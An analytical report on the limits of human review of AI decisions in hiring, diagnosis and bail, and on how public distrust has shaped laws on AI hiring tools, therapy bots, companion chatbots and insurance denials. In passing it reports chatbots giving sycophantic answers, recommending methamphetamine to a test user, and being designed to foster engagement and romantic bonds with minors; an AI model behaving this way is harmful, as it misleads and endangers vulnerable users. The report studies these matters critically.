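In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring advice. They asked 528 Americans to pick three of five candidates for a job, with four minutes to read everything. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. After excluding faulty trials, the researchers analysed 1,526 sets of choices.

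The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its bias. They based the moderate bias on what they had measured in real language models, and also tested its mirror image. With severe bias, the AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. These are the estimates for high-status jobs:

| AI's advice | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
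|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and reduced severe bias only a little. Even some who called the advice poor changed their choices when they saw it. However, the candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice did not mean choosing a weaker one, and most participants had little or no experience of hiring. The experiment is good evidence that people accept unfair recommendations, but weaker evidence that a recruiter would hire somebody incompetent on an AI's recommendation.

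Professionals are less likely to follow AI advice, but they are not much better at preventing discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, while others got advice from a model that either ignored gender and nationality or favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who got advice which kind of model they had.

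The staff followed both models to the same limited extent. Even when the AI rated an applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The AI still changed who was treated unfairly. Staff who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the biased model favoured men. Staff also overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

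### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

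Real systems make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and no patient's health depended on the answers in that study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a milder result from a trial with a working system. The AI gave pathologists a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 observations, and they did harm by adopting its error in only 12 of those.

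Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who could consult sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. The trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done worse.

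### Does using AI weaken the reviewer?

A doctor who leans on AI may gradually lose the skill needed to check it. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies in four Polish centres, which Sánchez also reviews. During some procedures, AI software highlighted possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent after.

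Nobody assigned the software at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. Inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

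The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. Its margin of error allows for a fall to about 23 percent among experienced doctors. The software had not helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

### When two heads are worse than one

People usually do better with AI than without it, but often worse than the AI would do alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

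The team's 2024 analysis of earlier systems suggests why. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in this analysis, pairs beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. Someone who knows birds can tell when the AI misidentifies one, but someone who can barely spot a fake review has no good basis for overruling a system that is better at it.

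Human overrides can make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Review can also introduce the bias it is supposed to catch. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

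Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American doctors cases that generalists had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' plans, but they left out many of its good recommendations and scored below leading AI models working alone. If they had added all its useful suggestions, their plans would have improved further and outscored the AI's, so the doctors did have something to contribute.

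Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having one check the other. Vaccaro and colleagues found better joint results where each handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect. The Swedish breast-screening trial divided the work between software and radiologists in a similar way but didn't test the software alone.

### How review can add errors

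Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 5 percent of them wrong. A reviewer catches 40 percent of its errors but wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct answers. All errors are equally serious. The system makes 50 errors, of which the reviewer catches 20 and misses 30. The reviewer also spoils 19 of the 950 correct answers:

errors after review = 30 + 19 = 49

All that work has removed one error. The result depends heavily on how good the AI is, as the same reviewer's record with three systems shows:

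| AI's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors missed | Errors added | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 16 | 136 |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 6 | about 20 | about 26 |

If an AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, human review reduces errors only when the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one (0.95 / 0.05). If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to do so. Reviewers of a more accurate AI therefore need to be more discerning, even though they get less practice at finding mistakes.

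The assumption that all errors are equally severe matters. If the 20 errors that review catches are missed cancers and the 19 it adds are unnecessary follow-up scans, the review is well worth having.

In an experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, looked at an AI system's answers and sources, and then answered again. Over 736 decisions, the doctors were wrong 215 times on their own and 128 times after seeing the AI's answers. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong only 92 times, so the doctors would have made fewer errors by accepting every answer it gave.

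### Which errors a reviewer can see

Human reviewers are best at catching a single error that conflicts with something they know. A bilingual nurse would correct a discharge note mistranslated as advice to take an anti-tank missile for pain. The staff who supervised Therabot corrected its inappropriate answers because they could read them.

A plausible error is much harder to catch. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. When doctors thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and it suggests that adding sources to an AI system's answers can make its mistakes more convincing.

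Reviewers also struggle to notice what is missing. In Wu's tests of AI models, more than 80 percent of the potentially severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. An incomplete plan can look as sensible as a complete one. In a small study that Sánchez describes, breast-screening staff found 71 percent of certain cancers unaided but only 39 percent with help from AI that had failed to flag them.

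Even careful review of a single case can't reveal a pattern that exists only across many. Doctors who saw Epic's sepsis alerts one patient at a time couldn't tell how many cases the model was missing. Recruiters have the same problem, and they also can't see what happens at other companies. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that applicants who sought several jobs screened by the same vendor's software were more likely to be rejected everywhere than if the companies had decided independently. To find this pattern, someone has to compare results across applicants and employers, which approving a shortlist doesn't involve.

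Human review is poorly suited to preventing some of the failures that lead people to ask for it. Bias in hiring is mostly a pattern across many decisions, so a recruiter who checks one shortlist at a time will struggle to stop it. Parents who fear that a robot would drop a baby need somebody close enough to catch the child, because a review afterwards comes too late. Someone who turns to a chatbot for emotional support at three in the morning usually has no human reviewing the conversation.

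## How much should public distrust decide where AI is used?

Since human review misses many of the failures people fear, governments may look for other ways to act on distrust. They can ban AI from a role, require evidence of safety before anyone uses it there, or leave the choice to parents, patients and employers. People have long disagreed about how closely governments should follow public opinion, including in earlier disputes over nuclear power, pesticides and toxic waste.

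### Should experts overrule public fear?

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued that public alarm makes governments spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. One example was a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, already clean enough for children to safely eat a little of its soil 70 days a year. Another $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp and no children played there. Breyer wanted a small group of civil servants, protected from political pressure, to compare risks across government and direct money to where it would save the most lives.

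The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion from psychology in *Laws of Fear* (2005). For example, people who can vividly picture a disaster often ignore how unlikely it is. Sunstein wanted experts insulated from politics to set priorities by weighing costs and benefits. For AI, such experts might spend less time on robot nannies, which hardly anyone uses, and more on software like the Arkansas system that cut disabled people's hours of care.

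This proposal needs measurements that barely exist for AI. Nobody knows how often childcare robots would injure children, and the incident databases miss hidden harms. Experts would also have to decide how many lost hours of home care are as bad as one needless investigation of a family, which is not a technical question. The public might not trust those experts either. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of mostly American and British research, found low to middling trust in technology companies to govern AI, and trust in governments was often not high either.

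Drawing on his research on dread and control, Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts, and that it includes legitimate concerns missing from experts' estimates. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that experts' estimates also contain value judgements, and that it matters whether people have consented to a risk and whether they share it fairly. Suppose two hiring tools each wrongly reject 50 of 1,000 good applicants. The first makes its mistakes at random, but everyone the second wrongly rejects is over 50 years old. The tools have the same error rate, but most people would think the second much worse.

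However, people can have sound values and false beliefs. A mother may be right to insist on a say in the risks her child runs and still be wrong about how large they are, so a government can respect her values without accepting her estimate. Respect for consent can also be a reason not to ban AI. If most voters want to keep AI out of teaching, a ban overrides the family that would gladly use an AI tutor because it can't afford a human one.

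The law professor Dan Kahan sees many disputes about risk as disputes about how people should live. In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue that people's worldviews shape what they think is dangerous. Someone who distrusts big business, for instance, will more readily believe that a factory is poisoning a river than someone who admires free enterprise. If they are right, experts who dismiss a fear may also be dismissing the values behind it. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) add that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply treating such fears as faulty reasoning.

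Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural differences in fear result from bounded rationality, meaning the limits on people's knowledge and reasoning. People pick up fears from those around them, and a belief about AI is no more likely to be true because one's friends share it. Kahan himself raised another objection, that a law endorsing one group's ideal of society imposes that ideal on everybody else, while dry talk of costs and benefits avoids the conflict. He suggested in Balkinization's *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005) that this might be the best defence of Sunstein's book.

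So far, AI in these roles has not divided Americans the way Kahan describes. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control, and California's Assembly passed its ban on companion chatbot toys almost unanimously. Kahan's theory seems to explain arguments about guns better than the rejection of robot nannies, though that could change if one party took up AI as a cause.

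### Which objections evidence can answer

Each side is more persuasive about one kind of objection. Objections about performance should be set aside if good evidence contradicts them, and experts are better placed than voters to collect that evidence. Objections of principle are claims about what kind of care or justice people want, so failure rates can't refute them and experts have no special authority over them.

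Most people seem to object to robot childcare both because they fear a child could be injured and because they think a child needs a carer capable of affection. The fear of injury is a reason to run trials with an adult close enough to intervene, and it should fade if robots prove safer than human childminders. Such results would not change the second view, which is a good reason for a parent to refuse a robot and for voters to keep robots out of nurseries they pay for. It is a weaker reason to stop other parents from using one, though the public has more say here than over an adult's own care because a child can't consent.

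In hiring, audits can test whether the fear of racial bias is justified, and the best recent ones have found small gaps or none. Wanting someone to be answerable is a matter of principle, but it doesn't require a ban. A law could make a named manager responsible for each rejection and give applicants a right to reasons. To be consistent, it should also cover human recruiters, since they too reject people without explanation, and anyone who demands reasons only when software is used is probably concerned with something other than accountability.

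An appeal to principle can also disguise prejudice. Pan American World Airways once refused to hire men as flight attendants, partly because passengers preferred women and supposedly found them more comforting. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* that this preference did not justify discrimination. Rejecting a chatbot presumably doesn't wrong the chatbot, but it can hurt people who depend on machines. A disabled father might need a robot to lift his baby, and neighbours who called this unnatural would be objecting to the only way he could care for the baby on his own.

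An objection that sounds like a matter of principle can also rest on a factual mistake. In Eriksson's survey, people with experience of a use of AI were less likely to call it unnatural, so the word may sometimes mean little more than "unfamiliar". One way to check is to ask people to imagine a better machine, as Friis and Riley did. A slower but better way is to see whether people still object after they have experienced the use themselves.

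### Which laws followed fear and which followed harm

Legislators have already acted on several of these objections. In the table, "what came first" means what was publicly known before the law passed, which is only indirect evidence of what persuaded legislators.

| Law | Public view of the role | What came first | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's high-risk list | Distrust of AI in hiring and grading | Fear and incidents | Main duties postponed to December 2027 |
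| New York City's hiring law | Strong distrust | Mostly fear of bias | In force since 2023, with little enforcement at first |
| Illinois's limits on AI therapy | Moderate distrust | Fear and a failed test | Took effect in August 2025 |
| State laws on companion chatbots | Acceptance, since weakening | Deaths and lawsuits | In force in California and New York, others to follow |
| State laws on insurance decisions | Strong distrust | Fear and reported refusals | California's took effect in January 2025 |

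The European Union's AI Act covers the most roles. Its high-risk list includes analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The European Commission proposed the list in 2021, after the failures of Amazon's hiring tool and England's A-level formula but before ChatGPT. This may be why the list covers hiring and grading, where people distrust AI, but not companion chatbots.

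The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The amendment also exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements and lets the Commission write separate safety rules for it. A childcare robot, the least accepted of the eight uses compared earlier, would probably count as machinery, so the Act's main rules may not apply to it directly. At the same time, the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a harm that is already common in the incident records.

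New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, two years before the first American settlement over biased hiring software. Employers that use hiring software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use it. The law sets no limit on how much bias the audit may find, and it doesn't require a check for age bias, the subject of the group claim against Workday.

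*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students looked up 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The remaining employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only software that replaces or overrules human judgement or counts for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer can avoid the audit requirement by having a recruiter give the score less weight, although people asked to choose between candidates often copy biased recommendations.

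New York State's comptroller audited the law's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and is paying closer attention to algorithmic decisions.

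Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) explains that the law bars AI from making therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administration and support. The law's stated aims include protecting patients and therapists' jobs. According to Medical Design & Development's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, both chambers passed it unanimously, and the official announcement mentioned a chatbot that had recommended methamphetamine to a former addict. The addict was a fictional user in a test, so no one was injured.

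The Illinois law makes much the same distinction as Eriksson's participants, who accepted emotional support from AI more readily than an AI psychologist. But the law doesn't appear to cover a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy. Illinois may therefore restrict a product like Therabot, which did well in a randomised trial, more tightly than ChatGPT, which several families blame for deaths.

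States passed laws on companion chatbots after deaths, although people had found AI fairly acceptable in that role. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, both after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's suicide. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, but injured people can sue under California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with such laws by mid-2026, though Arizona's governor vetoed a bill.

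The newer laws address the causes of harm more directly. Oregon's and Washington's, which take effect in January 2027, also cover how companies design chatbots to keep people talking, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington restricts chatbots that build romantic bonds with minors or press them to spend money to keep a relationship going, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Several states require chatbots to remind users periodically that they aren't human, but these reminders do nothing to correct a sycophantic answer.

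Insurance is the clearest case where public fear of AI matches the incidents. In 2023, journalists reported on Cigna's rapid refusals and naviHealth's predictions, and patients sued. California then passed a law that lets only a doctor or other qualified professional refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Arizona followed in 2025. But UnitedHealth already says its medical directors make these decisions, so such a law helps only if somebody checks how they make them. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so state laws like these would probably not have helped Gene Lokken.

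### How to inform public opinion

Public opinion would be a better guide if people could see how AI performs in each role. Governments could require companies to report serious incidents, as medical device makers already must, and to name the role the AI was filling. Calculating incident rates would also require knowing how many people use a product for each role, such as tutoring or emotional support. Even public bodies struggle to supply this information. New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

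Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 Australians in which nine in ten said that safeguards such as incident reporting and independent audits would increase their trust. Honest reports could just as easily reduce trust, and that would be justified in cases like the hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs.

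People also need time to think about what they learn. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot, let them question experts who disagree, and ask them to agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll involves similar discussions, but participants don't try to agree. They answer the same questions before and after, so researchers can see how their opinions changed.

In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a deliberative poll on chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, more participants thought AI had a positive effect. Most also accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. But Meta sells chatbots, so it had an interest in the results. A general question about AI's effects also doesn't show whether participants changed their opinions of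 particular roles.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports a British experiment that compared roles, using two five-day citizens' juries of 18 people. Jurors chose between more accurate systems that could not explain their decisions and less accurate ones that could. In medicine they preferred accuracy, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Jurors still wanted different things from a diagnosis and a job rejection after deliberating, which supports treating accountability in hiring as a real value rather than a misunderstanding.

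People who deliberate can also judge a project separately from the technology it uses. In 2017, South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. At first, about 37 percent wanted to finish them, 28 percent wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. After studying the question, 60 percent wanted to finish them and 40 percent wanted to stop, but a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. Citizens in a similar exercise on childcare robots might approve a supervised trial and still reject robots as a normal way to raise children.

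These methods have a flaw as a guide to democratic decisions. The participants start out resembling the public, but by the end they know far more than other voters, who may not accept a conclusion they didn't help reach.

### Which mistake is worse?

A government that follows distrust may keep useful AI out of a role, and one that ignores it may let in AI that does harm. A simple rule compares the two:

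keep AI out if p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the chance that AI would do more harm than good in the role, H is the net harm if it does, and B is the net benefit if it doesn't. Rearranged, the rule is to keep AI out if p is greater than B / (B + H).

It can be reasonable to be very cautious about AI in one role and relaxed about it in another, even if AI is equally likely to fail in both, because the possible harms and benefits differ. To use invented numbers, suppose a childcare robot would do 100 units of harm if it failed and 5 units of good if it worked. The benefit is small because most families who could afford the robot have other options. A government should then refuse it if the risk of failure is above about 5 percent (5 / 105). If software that helps radiologists would do 10 units of harm or 20 of good, a government should refuse it only if the risk is above about 67 percent (20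 / 30).

Experts and the public could divide the work of applying this rule. Experts can estimate p from trials and incident rates. The public has a claim to decide the sizes of H and B, because they depend partly on what people value. An objection on principle also counts against using the machine, even if it never makes a mistake.

Shrader-Frechette argued that when the facts are uncertain, regulators should try harder to keep out dangerous technologies than to let in safe ones, because the public has less power and information than the companies that profit. This is persuasive where the technology affects children, who can't protect themselves, but less so where the existing service also does harm. Going by the Swedish breast-screening trial, banning the AI software would mean finding about 1,400 fewer cancers for every million women screened, though some of those cancers would never have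 caused illness.

An absolute safety standard can lead to the same mistake. In Noetel's survey, 94 percent of Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Doctors don't meet that standard, so a regulator that applied it to diagnosis could exclude software that makes fewer errors than they do.

A ban also prevents people from learning whether the ban was justified. If nobody may use a childcare robot, people can't find out whether it is safe, whereas a small supervised trial limits the harm and still produces evidence. California's four-year ban on companion chatbot toys at least has an end date, when legislators can review the evidence.

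Politicians are likely to notice harm from using AI much sooner than harm from not using it. A woman whose cancer was missed because her clinic had no AI won't know she has a reason to complain, while parents who lose a child after months of chatbot conversations can sue and testify. But lawsuits and testimony come only after the harm. Distrust gives the maker of a robot nanny a reason to prove that it is safe before selling it, and companies whose chatbots people already confide in have had much less reason to do so.
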